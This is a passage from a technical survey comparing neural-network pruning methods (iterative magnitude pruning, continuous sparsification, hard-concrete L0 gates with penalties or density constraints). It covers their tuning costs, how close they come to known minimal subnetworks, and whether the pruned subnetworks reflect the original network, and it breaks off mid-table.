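Gale and colleagues gave every layer of ResNet-50 the same density. The first layer contains only 0.037% of the network's weights. At a density of 2% it keeps 188 weights, fewer than three for each channel it computes, and all the network's information about the image has to pass through them. Only one of the settings they tried at this density finished training without numerical errors. The errors disappeared when they left the first layer unpruned.

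They then kept the whole first layer, pruned the last layer no further than 20% density, and trained for 50% longer. At an overall density of 20%, the network scored 76.52%, 0.17 points below the full network. With these changes, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout at all but the lowest densities, even though it still ranked the weights within each layer by size. Because they changed the layer densities and the training time together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. If the gradual pruning in the ImageNet table used the same density in every layer, these changes might also make its accuracy fall more slowly as density decreases.

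How the remaining weights are divided among layers matters less when magnitude pruning ranks all the weights in one list. Savarese and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to a density of 5.8% in a single round, once with CS and once with global magnitude pruning. CS pruned the early layers roughly twice as aggressively, yet both subnetworks scored over 91%. So at least at this density, quite different divisions can work about equally well.

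The length of training can also reverse a ranking. On TinyImageNet at 5% density, the hard-concrete gates of Gallego-Posada and colleagues had an error of 44.0%. Magnitude pruning had an error of 46.0% after 40 epochs of fine-tuning, 44.2% after 80 and 43.8% after 120, so the gates would have ranked first if fine-tuning had stopped at 80 epochs. These counts leave out the training of the original network. Magnitude pruning used 240 epochs in total, compared with 120 for the gates.

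Accuracy also depends on whether the surviving weights keep their trained values. At 5% density in the ImageNet table, gradual pruning beats IMP by 1.4 points, but gradual pruning kept its trained weights, while the IMP subnetwork was reset to weights from early in training and retrained. Resetting and retraining lowers the accuracy of CS by 1.3 points at about the same density, so it could account for all of gradual pruning's apparent advantage.

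Gale and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind. They applied masks from their best magnitude-pruned models and retrained the resulting networks from the original initial weights or from new random ones. The retrained networks never equalled the pruned models, on either the Transformer or ResNet-50, and fell further behind as density decreased. Doubling the training time for the networks with new weights only narrowed the difference. Gale and colleagues rewound the weights to the start of training, which later work found to be too early for large networks, so the test does not rule out matching subnetworks. It does show that the smallest network that performs a task can be much smaller than the smallest one that can be retrained to perform it.

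### Small networks for logical and arithmetic tasks

These comparisons used image classifiers and a translation model, and the pruned networks were still far too large to read. CS kept 12.3% of ResNet-20, which is about 33,000 weights, and 1.1% of ResNet-50 is about 280,000. By contrast, a network that computes a logical formula might start with a thousand weights and have a few dozen left after pruning.

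If the saving of 8% to 26% over IMP without rewinding held for a circuit of 50 connections, the circuit would shrink to between 46 and 37. Removing 13 connections would be useful, but a single 20% cut removes 10, so the size of IMP's last cuts could matter as much as the choice of method. The advantage of gates over a single magnitude cut is less relevant here, because pruning a small network in many rounds takes little compute.

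The warning about equal densities matters more for small networks. Consider a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 30 neurons and one output, which has 300 + 900 + 30 = 1,230 weights. Keeping 4% of every layer leaves 12, 36 and 1 weights. With a single connection into the output, only one neuron in the last hidden layer can affect the answer, and most of the other 48 connections are useless. A global ranking, or learned gates with one λ for the whole network, could divide the same 49 weights more sensibly.

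Gates for single weights may also be easier to train on such tasks. Gallego-Posada and colleagues attribute their difficulty training these gates to noisy gradients from small batches. A function of ten binary inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, so each training step can use all of them. This removes the batch noise, though sampling the hard-concrete gates would still add some.

The accuracy curves are likely to differ too. An image classifier usually loses accuracy gradually as weights are removed, so the reported subnetwork size depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. With some logical functions, accuracy drops abruptly. The parity function, for example, is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so a network that loses its connection to any one input can do no better than 50% accuracy. Thresholds of 95% and 99% may well select the same subnetwork here, and the comparison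 then depends on how many unnecessary connections each method leaves.

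## How much tuning each method needs

A comparison of final subnetwork sizes leaves out the runs that a user discards along the way. The number of discarded runs depends on what the user wants to control. An engineer may need a subnetwork of a size chosen in advance, with accuracy that is stable from run to run. Someone who wants to interpret the subnetwork also wants to know whether a new random seed (the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples) would give one of the same size. A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

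### What each setting does to the size

| Method | Setting | Effect on the final size |
|---|---|---|
| IMP | Fraction removed p and number of rounds n | Fix the density exactly, at (1 − p)^n |
| IMP | Global or per-layer ranking | None on the total, but changes each layer's part of it |
| IMP | Rewind point and training schedule | None in a given round, but affect whether that round passes |
| CS | Starting value of the gates, s0 | Strong: a higher s0 keeps more weights |
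| CS | Final sharpness κ_T | Small, in a direction that depends on s0 |
| CS | Penalty λ | Almost none at the usual values |
| CS | Number of rounds | Large for the first few, then small |
| Hard-concrete gates | Penalty λ | Strong but uneven |
| Hard-concrete gates | Initial probability of being open | Determines the density at which training starts |
| Hard-concrete gates | Gate learning rate, weight decay on the gates | Can prevent pruning altogether, or cause too much |
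| Hard-concrete gates | β, γ and ζ | Affect how many gates end at exactly 0; most users keep the 2017 values |
| Hard-concrete gates with a limit on density | Target ε | Caps the expected fraction of open gates |
| Hard-concrete gates with a limit on density | Step size η | Affects whether training reaches the target in time |

### IMP: the removal rate

With IMP, the user can choose any subnetwork size, and the number of weights left after a given round is the same for every seed. The user also has to choose p, the fraction of weights removed each round, and a larger p means fewer rounds. Savarese and colleagues tested rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% on ResNet-20 and found that the retrained subnetworks became less accurate when p rose to 40%. They conclude that IMP cannot use such aggressive rates if the subnetworks are to outperform the full network.

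Reaching a density of 2% with IMP takes 38 rounds if each round prunes p = 10% of the remaining weights, 18 at 20%, 8 at 40% and 5 at 60%. At 85 epochs per round, going from 20% to 40% would save 850 of 1,530 epochs but lower accuracy. The test included no rates between 20% and 40% and kept p constant throughout each run, so larger cuts in only the early rounds might still preserve accuracy. Still, a user who accepts the usual 20% has little left to tune.

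The seed can still change which round is the last to pass. On ResNet-20, the smallest matching subnetwork that IMP found with rewinding beat the full network by only 0.02 points, or two images in a test set of 10,000. One round earlier, at a density of 26.2%, the accuracy was 0.1 points higher. Because accuracy changes so little between these rounds, a different set of seeds could easily shift the last passing round by one, which changes the subnetwork's size by 20% or more.

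### CS: the starting value

In CS, the user controls the subnetwork's size through the starting value s0. Savarese and colleagues varied s0 from −0.3 to 0.3 on ResNet-20 and found that higher values consistently left many more weights. Because density always rises with s0, they suggest using binary search to find the value that gives the desired size. Each trial requires a complete run of CS.

Their ImageNet experiments indicate how finely the user has to set s0. Single rounds of CS on ResNet-50, from five starting values, gave five densities. Matching them in order, as the consistent effect of s0 implies, gives:

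| s0 | Density |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% |
| −0.01 | 4.7% |
| −0.02 | 2.9% |
| −0.03 | 2.0% |
| −0.05 | 1.1% |

Lowering s0 by 0.01 removed about a quarter to two fifths of the remaining weights, more than a standard round of IMP removes. Changing the subnetwork's size by 10% at a time would require changing s0 by only 0.002 to 0.004. The useful range of s0 also differs between networks, since the ResNet-20 experiments used starting values as low as −0.3.

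The final sharpness κ_T needs much less tuning. Among values between 50 and 200, the highest gave the best accuracy in all three combinations of the other settings, but accuracy changed little between 100 and 200. Savarese and colleagues recommend 150 or 200. The effect of κ_T on the subnetwork's size is harder to explain. Raising κ_T left more weights when the gates started at −0.2 or −0.3, and fewer when they started at 0.05. A higher κ_T freezes the gates earlier, but that alone should have the opposite effect, because gates then have less time to cross zero from the side they started on.

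With κ_T fixed and λ having almost no effect, CS has only one setting to tune. The method doesn't fix the number of surviving weights, so a new seed can change the subnetwork's size as well as its accuracy. Savarese and colleagues ran three seeds and plotted the variation as error bars, but did not list the size of the smallest matching subnetwork for each seed.

### The L0 penalty: flat, then sudden

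With hard-concrete gates, λ is supposed to control the size. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet with one gate per channel and increased λ tenfold at a time. They applied the penalty either to the fraction of open gates in each layer separately or to the fraction in the whole network. These are the expected fractions of open gates at the end of training:

| λ | Penalty on each layer | Penalty on the whole network |
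|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 87.8% | 84.8% |
| 0.001 | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| 0.1 | 35.9% | 73.6% |
| 1 | Collapse | Collapse |

"Collapse" means that the penalty was strong enough to close every gate in some layer. Gallego-Posada and colleagues describe density staying above 80% over several orders of magnitude of penalty strength, then suddenly dropping below 40%. That fits the layer-by-layer penalty, but with one penalty on the whole network, density went straight from 74% to collapse.

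Part of the response is flat because the gates start out 92% open in expectation, and a penalty that is weak compared with the loss barely changes that. The user learns almost nothing from these runs about which λ to try next.

A value of λ that works on one task may not work on another. With λ = 0.1 applied to the whole network, the same Wide ResNet kept 48% of its gates open on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. Papers also scale the penalty differently. Louizos and colleagues divide it by the number of training examples, whereas Gallego-Posada and colleagues divide it by the number of weights. For a Wide ResNet with 36.5 million weights and 50,000 training images, the same λ gives a penalty 730 times as large under the first convention.

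With a fixed penalty λ, the size of the subnetwork also varies with the random seed. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, a λ of 0.1 left 48.1% (± 2 points) of gates open, while a direct limit of 50% left 50.00% (± 0.01 points) open. The average error was 4.02% in both cases.

### Why some sizes may have no λ

A finer search over λ might find the missing sizes, but for some problems no λ will, as in the earlier example with two weights and lowest losses of 4, 3 and 0. If we plot the lowest achievable loss against the number of weights kept, all points with the same value of loss + λ × count lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimising this total means raising the line from below until it touches the curve. The line can touch the curve where it bulges downwards, but passes beneath any stretch that bulges upwards, so no λ selects the sizes there.

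Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how extreme this can be with a problem in one variable. Let x lie between 0 and π/2, let the loss be cos x, and let the quantity to limit be sin x, which stands in for size. If the size may not exceed 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, with a loss of 0.87. The penalised version minimises

cos x + c × sin x.

For any c, this function is lowest at one of the two ends. At x = 0 it equals 1, and at x = π/2 it equals c. A coefficient of 0.99 therefore gives the full size of 1, and a coefficient of 1.01 gives a size of 0. No coefficient gives a size in between.

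The resemblance to the ResNet-18 results suggests a shared cause but does not prove one. Those runs changed λ by a factor of ten at a time, so they could have skipped the useful values, and gradient descent does not find the true minimum of the penalised objective. On smaller networks, intermediate values of λ did give intermediate densities. A user who sees a sudden drop can't easily tell the two explanations apart, because checking the curve for upward bulges would require solving the problem at each size first.

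### Setting the density instead of the penalty

Gallego-Posada and colleagues avoid the search over λ by letting the user state the density:

minimise the loss, subject to (expected fraction of open gates) ≤ ε.

Training still uses loss + λ × density, but λ now changes as training proceeds. It starts at zero, and after every step

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (fraction open − ε)).

While too many gates are open, the Lagrange multiplier λ grows until the penalty outweighs the loss and gates begin to close. Once the network meets the target, λ shrinks.

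With this update, λ can take a long time to come down. Suppose the target is 30%, η is 0.001 and 90% of the gates are open for the first 1,000 steps. Then λ rises by 0.0006 per step, to 0.6. If the density now drops to 29%, the excess is −0.01 and λ falls by only 0.00001 per step, so undoing the increase would take 60,000 steps. Meanwhile, the penalty keeps closing gates that the target allows to stay open. Gallego-Posada and colleagues fix this with "dual restarts", which set λ to zero as soon as the network meets the target. Training then minimizes only the loss. The density drifts back up slightly, λ starts to grow again, and the network settles close to the target.

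To test this on MNIST, Gallego-Posada and colleagues took the pruned networks of Louizos and colleagues, calculated the fraction of gates each had kept, and used those fractions as targets. For Lenet-300-100 with a single target of 33%, their network had 198, 233 and 100 units in its three layers, compared with 219, 214 and 100 in the network from Louizos and colleagues. Its lowest error during training was 1.36%, compared with a reported 1.4%. With a target of 30% for every layer, they got 243, 89 and 29 units, compared with 266, 88 and 33. Each result took one setting and no search, but Gallego-Posada and colleagues already knew which sizes would work.

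The limit applies to gates, not weights, so a user who wants a certain number of weights has to allow for the difference. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the gates in each layer of this network, 23% stayed open but only 3.4% of the weights survived, because a weight needs an open gate at both ends. The limit also applies to the network with randomly sampled gates used in training rather than to the final mask, so it works well only if the gates separate into open and closed. They mention an existing technique that could constrain the final density directly, but they do not try it.

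The constraint controlled density least accurately at the lowest targets. With one gate per weight and a target of 1%, Lenet-300-100 kept 2.6% of its gates open. The paper attributes the miss to using the same η for every target, and says tuning it should help. The TinyImageNet experiments used a different η for each target, from 0.00009 at 20% density to 0.002 at 1%. The constraint therefore replaces a search over λ with a smaller one over η.

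How sensitive the result is to η probably depends on the problem. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 step sizes on a simple classification task with a constraint on the average prediction, and 15 of them, from about 0.002 to 100, reached the target. They also tried the same 20 values as fixed penalties and none worked, although they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did.

Constraints can in principle reach sizes that no fixed λ can, but the plain update may not get there. On the cosine problem, it made x swing around the solution or stop at one end. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the swings with a term proportional to the current excess, which adds another setting. With this term, training found the right answer at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw only brief oscillations in the neural networks without damping.

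### The cost of finding λ by bisection

To measure what the constraint saves, Gallego-Posada and colleagues searched for the λ that would give a density of 50% on MNIST, to within one percentage point. They started from two values whose densities lay on either side of the target and repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale. The search took at least six complete training runs. Ramirez and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with these results:

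| Run | λ | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Starting value | 1 | 25.3% |
| 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

That makes seven runs, while the constrained method needs only one. A constrained run took 8.30 minutes, compared with 8.17 for a run of the other method, so the total time falls from about 57 minutes to about 8.

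Ramirez and colleagues also claim that going below the target density hurts performance, but their figures do not support this. Training accuracy was 99.97% at densities of both 84.5% and 25.3%. Someone looking for the smallest accurate network would have preferred the second starting value to the result of the search, and would then have tried a larger λ.

### When the accuracy is known and the size is not

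A person who wants to read a network usually knows the accuracy they need but not the size, so choosing the size in advance is of little use to them. If they set a limit on density, they still have to guess the right limit over repeated runs. The lack of size control also does little harm to a search over λ, because after each run the user only checks whether the subnetwork is accurate enough, then raises λ if it is and lowers λ if it isn't.

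Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable and penalties for preferences. For the reader of networks, accuracy is the requirement and size is the preference, which suggests reversing the constraint:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ.

Training would minimise count + μ × loss, with μ growing while the loss is above τ and shrinking while it is below. In principle, one run would find both the size and the subnetwork. Neither group tried this for pruning, and it would be harder than limiting the density. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the user has to set a threshold on the loss instead, as Gao and colleagues did with their target of 0.15. The fraction of open gates can be computed exactly from the gate parameters, but the loss is estimated from one batch and one random mask, so μ would respond to noise.

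Dual restarts also look riskier in this version. Resetting μ would leave training to minimise only the count, so it would close gates regardless of what they do until the loss crossed the threshold again. Resetting λ is harmless because it leaves training to minimise the loss.

### Counting the runs

Suppose a network has 10,000 weights and the smallest acceptable subnetwork has about 50. To bracket that size, the user needs one subnetwork that passes and a slightly smaller one that fails.

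With p = 20%, IMP leaves 59 weights after 23 rounds and 47 after 24. If the 59-weight network passes and the 47-weight network fails, the search has taken 25 training runs, counting the last retraining. The user can then return to the saved 59-weight network and try sizes in between, halving the gap each time. Four more runs narrow the gap to a single weight.

For learned masks, suppose the user knows only that the subnetwork should have between 10 and 1,000 weights. That range spans 21 steps of 20%, so finding the right step by bisection takes seven trials, including one at each end of the range. Narrowing the size to within one weight takes about ten trials in all. These figures assume that each trial halves the remaining range of sizes, which is optimistic where size responds unevenly to the penalty.

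| Method | Training runs per trial | Runs for a 20% bracket | Runs for a one-weight bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMP, p = 20% | 1 | 25 | 29 |
| CS, five rounds and a retraining | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| CS, one round with fine-tuning included | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Hard-concrete gates, search over λ | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Hard-concrete gates, search over ε | 1 | 7 | 10 |

The single-round methods need the fewest runs. With many machines, they can also finish sooner, because the runs for 21 values of s0 or ε can happen in parallel, while the rounds of IMP must happen one after another.

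But bisection relies on every trial giving the right result. If an unlucky seed makes a good size fail, the search discards the half of the range that contains the answer, and later trials cannot recover it. Repeating each trial with three seeds reduces this risk but triples the number of training runs. IMP is easier to check, because the user can run a few more rounds after the first failure to see whether a smaller subnetwork passes. On tasks such as parity, where accuracy drops abruptly, a wrong result is less likely with any method.

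The table also assumes that the user has already found good values for all the other settings. This is reasonable for IMP, whose defaults worked on every network that Renda and colleagues tried. It is less reasonable for hard-concrete gates, which needed a new gate learning rate for Wide ResNets and a different optimiser for gates on single weights. If a user has to try four gate learning rates, the seven runs become 28, and the gates no longer have an advantage over IMP.

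## How close the methods come to the true minimum

On ResNet-20, CS found a smaller matching subnetwork than IMP, but nobody knows the size of the smallest one. Both methods could be close to that size or could be keeping ten times too many weights. Measuring how far they are from the minimum requires a task with a known answer. Researchers have made such tasks by hiding a hand-built solution inside a larger network. They have also approximated the answer by using a network small enough for a computer to try many of its masks.

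### Solutions hidden by hand

Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, hid solutions to three tasks in randomly initialised networks of ReLU neurons:

- **A single ReLU.** The network must output max(0, x). One neuron per layer is enough, so a network with five layers of weights needs five weights. With 100 neurons in each hidden layer, that is five out of 30,200, a density of 0.017%.
- **Nested rings.** The network must assign a point in the plane to one of four rings around the origin, which depends only on x1² + x2². The hand-built solution folds the plane. Its first two layers compute the absolute values of x1 and x2, which moves every point into one quadrant, and later layers fold that quadrant again along its diagonal and further axes. A layer near the output then approximates the squares with straight-line segments.
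- **A helix.** The network must turn one number into three coordinates on a spiral. An early layer divides the curve into straight segments, and the later layers mostly pass the values on.

Five weights is the true minimum for the ReLU. The other two solutions are small but not necessarily minimal, so a pruning method could in principle find smaller ones.

Copying a solution straight into the larger network would give it away. A few weights have to produce as large an output as thousands of random ones, so they would stand out by size. Fischer and Burkholz therefore disguise them, working from the input layer to the output. For each hand-built neuron with weights θ, they look for the random neuron whose weights m are closest to θ after rescaling, which means minimising

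‖θ − c·m‖, where c = θ·m / ‖m‖².

They replace m with θ/c and compensate for the factor c in the next layer. For example, if θ is (0.8, 0.6) and m is (0.10, 0.05), then c is 8.8 and the planted weights are 0.091 and 0.068, about the size of the random ones they replace.

### What pruning recovered

Fischer and Burkholz first tried one-shot pruning, which scores the weights of the untrained network once, deletes all but the target number, and trains the rest. At moderate densities, every method found trainable subnetworks for the rings and the ReLU, and so did random deletion. None worked on the helix. At densities of 1% and below, all failed on every task.

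The failed networks had often lost an entire layer, a problem known as layer collapse. Once a layer has no connections, the output no longer depends on the input, and retraining cannot repair this. Small layers are especially vulnerable. In the ReLU network, the first layer has only 100 of the 30,200 weights, so randomly deleting all but five weights would empty it in about 98% of runs.

Reserving some weights for every layer prevents empty layers but doesn't guarantee an unbroken path from input to output. If the ReLU network kept one random weight in each of its five layers, those weights would form such a path about once in 100 million tries. Fischer and Burkholz tried a fixed density per layer with GraSP, a method that scores weights by their effect on the gradients, but the paths were still broken.

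With ten rounds of training and pruning, with rewinding, magnitude pruning, SNIP (which estimates each weight's effect on the loss) and SynFlow (which scores each weight by the strength of the paths running through it) found far smaller subnetworks for the rings. They also succeeded on the helix at moderate densities. On the rings, SynFlow found a working subnetwork as small as the planted solution, though not necessarily the planted one. No method got below about 10% density on the two regression tasks, the ReLU and the helix. For the ReLU, that is about 3,000 weights, although five are enough for the task.

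The 10% figure is rough, because Fischer and Burkholz tested only densities of 50%, 10%, 1% and the planted density. A method that passed at 10% and failed at 1% might have passed at 3%. They also used ten rounds for every target, so smaller targets required larger cuts. Each round removed 21% of the remaining weights for a target of 10%, 37% for 1%, and 58% for the five-weight solution. Savarese and colleagues had found that IMP gets worse when cuts reach 40%. At its usual 20%, IMP would take 39 rounds to reach five weights. The experiment shows that ten rounds are too few, but not how close IMP would come with smaller cuts.

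### Known answers for learned masks

Edge-Popup was the only learned mask that Fischer and Burkholz tested. It trains a score for every weight and keeps those with the highest scores, but never trains the weights themselves. On the rings, it found a working subnetwork at 50% density, and reached reasonable accuracy at 10% when the density fell gradually during training. It found no good subnetwork on the regression tasks.

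Fischer and Burkholz tested whether Edge-Popup fails to find smaller subnetworks because none exist. They pruned the image-recognition network VGG16 to a density of 1% with SynFlow, trained the result, and planted it in an untrained VGG16. Edge-Popup could not recover the planted subnetwork, so the failure was in the search.

This is weak evidence about the learned masks discussed so far, because Fischer and Burkholz did not test hard-concrete gates or CS. Edge-Popup has no L0 penalty and can use only random weights. Sreenivasan, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Rare Gems*, note that below about 5% density it works poorly even by the standards of masks on untrained networks. Their own method trains a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, rounds it to get the mask, and penalises the squares of these numbers. With 1.4% of the weights of an image-recognition network, it reached 84.6% accuracy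 on CIFAR-10 before any weight was trained, while Edge-Popup did no better than a trivial classifier. This result also makes it harder to claim that a mask reveals what a network has learned, since choosing the mask was enough to reach that accuracy.

In one test with known answers, hard-concrete gates recovered two circuits exactly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put gates on the connections between a Transformer's components and kept its weights frozen. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a Transformer, to produce one network that reverses a list and another that computes the proportion of x's so far in a sequence. But two programs are a small sample, and a network has far fewer connections between components than individual weights. A compiled network also has less redundancy than a trained one, so the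 search is less likely to be misled.

On GPT-2, where the true minimum is unknown, Bhaskar and colleagues compared their gates with a greedy method that tests connections one at a time and deletes those with little effect. In a task about which name completes a sentence, the circuit found with gates was as faithful to the model's output as the greedy circuit, with 2.65 times fewer connections. The greedy circuit was therefore far from minimal, and the learned circuit may be too.

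Researchers can test a method on linear regression, without a neural network, by generating data from a few of the available inputs and checking whether the method finds them. In *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection via Gradient-Based Optimization*, Yin, Ho and colleagues (2020) gave each input a gate that is open with a trainable probability, and they report finding the true inputs among thousands in seconds. They also prove that the exact average gradient leads to the right answer if the inputs are independent, there is enough data, λ is suitable and not too many gates are open at the start. Features inside a trained network are rarely independent, so the guarantee does not carry over to pruning.

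### Searching a small network by brute force

Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, searched for small solutions instead of planting them. They used ReLU networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 16 neurons to separate two arms of an angular spiral. They first trained networks with every combination of layer widths from 1 to 16 and kept the smallest combination that reached the target accuracy. They then applied different masks to this smaller network and trained each result. The table gives the fewest nonzero parameters, including biases, with which each method reached the target.

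| Method | 95% accuracy | 99.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 30 | 45 |
| IMP with rewinding | 44 | – |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | – | 61 |
| RigL, which deletes and regrows connections | 52 | 84 |

The best pruning method at 95% was IMP, which kept 47% more parameters than the search did, and the best at 99.5% was gradual magnitude pruning, which kept 36% more. The true gap is larger, because the search did not find the minimum either. When Zhang and Papyan repeated the search from the initial weights of its best networks, it found smaller solutions, with 26 and 38 parameters.

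To check whether the search had succeeded because of a lucky start, they also gave the pruning methods its initial weights, but the methods still fell short. Starting from narrower networks helped more. At a width of 256, all the methods largely failed, mostly because they left connections that led nowhere. With the best widths from the search, two of 18,954 pruning runs matched or beat the search's first results, one of them with 40 parameters at 99.68% accuracy. It can therefore help to start with the narrowest network that learns the task and to remove dead ends before counting connections.

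As in the planted experiments, IMP had to make large cuts. Zhang and Papyan pruned the full network from 560 weights to 30 or 40 in four rounds, so each round removed about half of the remaining weights. They did not test hard-concrete gates or CS, so their results do not show how close those methods come to the true minimum.

### A trap with three connections

A small example shows how pruning can stop at twice the minimum and still look finished. Suppose a network must output x1 + x2, where the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. Its output neuron receives three features:

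h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1, h3 = x2.

Training has given h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 and h3 = x2 weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The output is 0.4(x1 + x2) + 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2, which equals x1 + x2. With a weight of 1, h1 alone would give the same output.

Magnitude pruning deletes h1 because its weight, 0.4, is the smallest. Retraining raises the other two weights to 1, which restores the correct output. Deleting either h2 or h3 now causes an error of 1, which retraining cannot reduce, so pruning stops with two connections.

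This subnetwork passes the usual check of minimality, because removing any single connection breaks it. In the terms of Hadad and colleagues, it is even subset-minimal, but it isn't cardinally minimal, since h1 alone would be smaller. Testing the surviving connections can't reveal this, because the smaller solution uses a connection that pruning has already deleted. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of simulated fly vision, describes its pruned circuits as "greedy, one-step irreducible sets rather than globally minimal circuits".

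Ranking connections by their effect on the loss does not avoid the problem. The table gives the squared error of each subnetwork, both with the trained weights frozen and after retraining. By symmetry, h3 can replace h2 in any row.

| Connections kept | Error with frozen weights | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| h2 and h3 | 0.32 | 0 |
| h1 and h2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| h1 only | 0.72 | 0 |
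| h2 only | 1.16 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 2 |

Deleting h1 raises the loss by 0.4² × 2 = 0.32, since h1 has a variance of 2, while deleting h2 or h3 raises it by 0.6² = 0.36. So h1 is also the connection whose removal raises the loss least.

Learned gates that start almost fully open tend toward the same result. Suppose each gate is open with probability π and the weights stay frozen. If we average over the other gates, as the gradient formula of Yin and colleagues does, opening the gate of h1 lowers the error by 1.28 − 0.96π, and opening that of h2 lowers it by 0.84 − 0.48π. At π = 0.99, the reductions are 0.33 and 0.36, so if λ rises slowly from zero, the gate of h1 closes first. With h1 gone, h2 and h3 each lower the error by 0.84, so both stay open until λ exceeds 0.84. Yet once λ passes 0.40, h1 alone has a lower total of error and penalty than h2 and h3 together.

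Training favours h1 instead if the gates start less than about 92% open. At π = 0.5, h1 is worth 0.80 and h2 only 0.60. Training deterministic gates also favours h1 whenever they start below 1, because when all the gates equal g, the slope of the error is 1.6(1 − g) for h1 and 1.2(1 − g) for h2. If the method refits the weights for every sampled mask, as the regression method of Yin and colleagues does, h1 is worth twice as much as h2 at any π. Learned masks therefore have several ways to avoid this trap that magnitude pruning lacks, but one constructed example does not show that they avoid most traps.

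### Restarts, regrowth and exhaustive search

The simplest remedy is to train again from different initial weights. In the example, h1 is the sum of h2 and h3, so each step of gradient descent changes w1 by the sum of the changes to w2 and w3, and w1 − w2 − w3 stays constant. Initial weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 lead to the trap. Starting at zero leads to weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and magnitude pruning then finds the right answer. Weight decay pulls the weights towards the same solution.

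If the initial weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.3, about 17% of runs end in the trap, and at least one of three restarts would almost certainly avoid it. Restarts help less when there are many traps, because only about one run in 40 would avoid 20 independent traps of this kind. Gao and colleagues ran 32 rounds of eight parallel pruning jobs to find good settings for their learned masks, which also gave them 256 chances to find a small circuit.

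Regrowth lets deleted connections return. RigL, for example, regularly deletes small weights and restores the connections where the loss has the steepest slope. But once h2 and h3 have weights of 1, the error is zero, so the slope for h1 is also zero. RigL must first break the network, for example by deleting h2. The slopes for h1 and h2 are then equal, so RigL is equally likely to restore either one. If it restores h1, retraining lowers the weight of h3 to zero, and the next cut can remove h3. In Zhang and Papyan's experiments, RigL did worse than magnitude pruning, so regrowth does not reliably close the gap. However, the RigL networks were sparse from the start, so the experiments don't show whether regrowth would help at the end of IMP.

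Adding connections one at a time can also stall when several must work together. In *FlyHack*, this kind of search failed to restore the target behaviour in any of ten models within 60 additions. Adding whole cell types succeeded in six of them, but those additions contained 71 to 164 connections, so the one-at-a-time search may have stopped too early.

Of these remedies, only a final exhaustive search can prove that a result is minimal, and the proof applies only to the masks searched. The table assumes that a computer can test 10,000 masks per second with frozen weights, or retrain one network per second.

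| Search | Candidates | Frozen weights | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mask on 20 connections | 1.05 million | 2 minutes | 12 days |
| Every mask on 30 connections | 1.07 billion | 30 hours | 34 years |
| Remove any 3 of 50 connections | 19,600 | 2 seconds | 5 hours |
| Remove any 2 of 50 and restore 1 of 950 deleted ones | 1.16 million | 2 minutes | 13 days |

Only the last search could reach the smaller subnetwork, by replacing h2 and h3 with h1. This swap requires retraining, because h1 at its old weight of 0.4 leaves an error of 0.72. The candidates can be tested independently, so 100 processors would finish the search in about three hours.

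Discarding redundant masks lets exhaustive search handle more weights. For the 95% target, Zhang and Papyan had 27 weights to choose from, which allow 134 million masks. They left out masks that disconnected a neuron and tried to keep one mask from each group that differed only in the order of the neurons. This left 25,992 masks, few enough to train them all. For the 99.5% target, with 47 weights, the same rules left 266 million masks, of which they checked only 63,208. Exhaustive search is therefore practical up to roughly 30 weights when the network is retrained for each mask.

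Linear regression allows much larger exact searches. Yin and colleagues report that mixed-integer optimisation, which can rule out large groups of masks without testing each one, raised the limit from about 30 inputs to thousands. Choosing which connections into a linear output neuron to keep is a linear regression problem if the rest of the network stays fixed, so this method could find the true minimum for that layer, but not for the whole network.

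## Whether the surviving subnetwork describes the original network

A subnetwork can be as small as possible and match the original network's accuracy without showing how the original network worked. The pruning method may have changed the weights, or the mask may have combined them in a way the original network never did.

### Frozen, joint and retrained weights

Pruning methods treat the weights in one of three ways:

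- **Frozen.** The weights keep their values, and only the mask changes.
- **Joint.** Gradient descent trains the gates and the weights at the same time.
- **Retrained.** The surviving weights train again after each deletion, starting from their trained values or from earlier ones.

If the weights are trained and then frozen while the mask is learned, the resulting subnetwork is part of the original network. Training the weights together with the mask, or retraining them after pruning, produces a small network that does the same task but may do it differently from the original.

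| Method | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|
| Single magnitude cut without retraining | Frozen |
| IMP with fine-tuning or continued training | Retrained from trained values |
| IMP with rewinding | Retrained from initial or early values |
| Hard-concrete gates as Louizos and colleagues used them | Joint |
| CS | Joint, often followed by fine-tuning or by rewinding and retraining |
| Hard-concrete or CS gates on a finished network | Frozen |
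| Supermasks and Edge-Popup | Frozen at random initial values |

When joint training starts from random weights, there is no original network to explain. The "full network" in an accuracy comparison is a separate network that the researchers trained without gates.

### Two identical neurons

A small example shows how the treatment of the weights affects the size of the answer. Suppose two identical neurons each supply half of a network's output:

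y = 0.5·h + 0.5·h,

where h is the neurons' shared value and the average of h² is 1. Let each neuron cost λ = 0.1. The table gives the squared error plus the penalty.

| Neurons kept | Frozen weights | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
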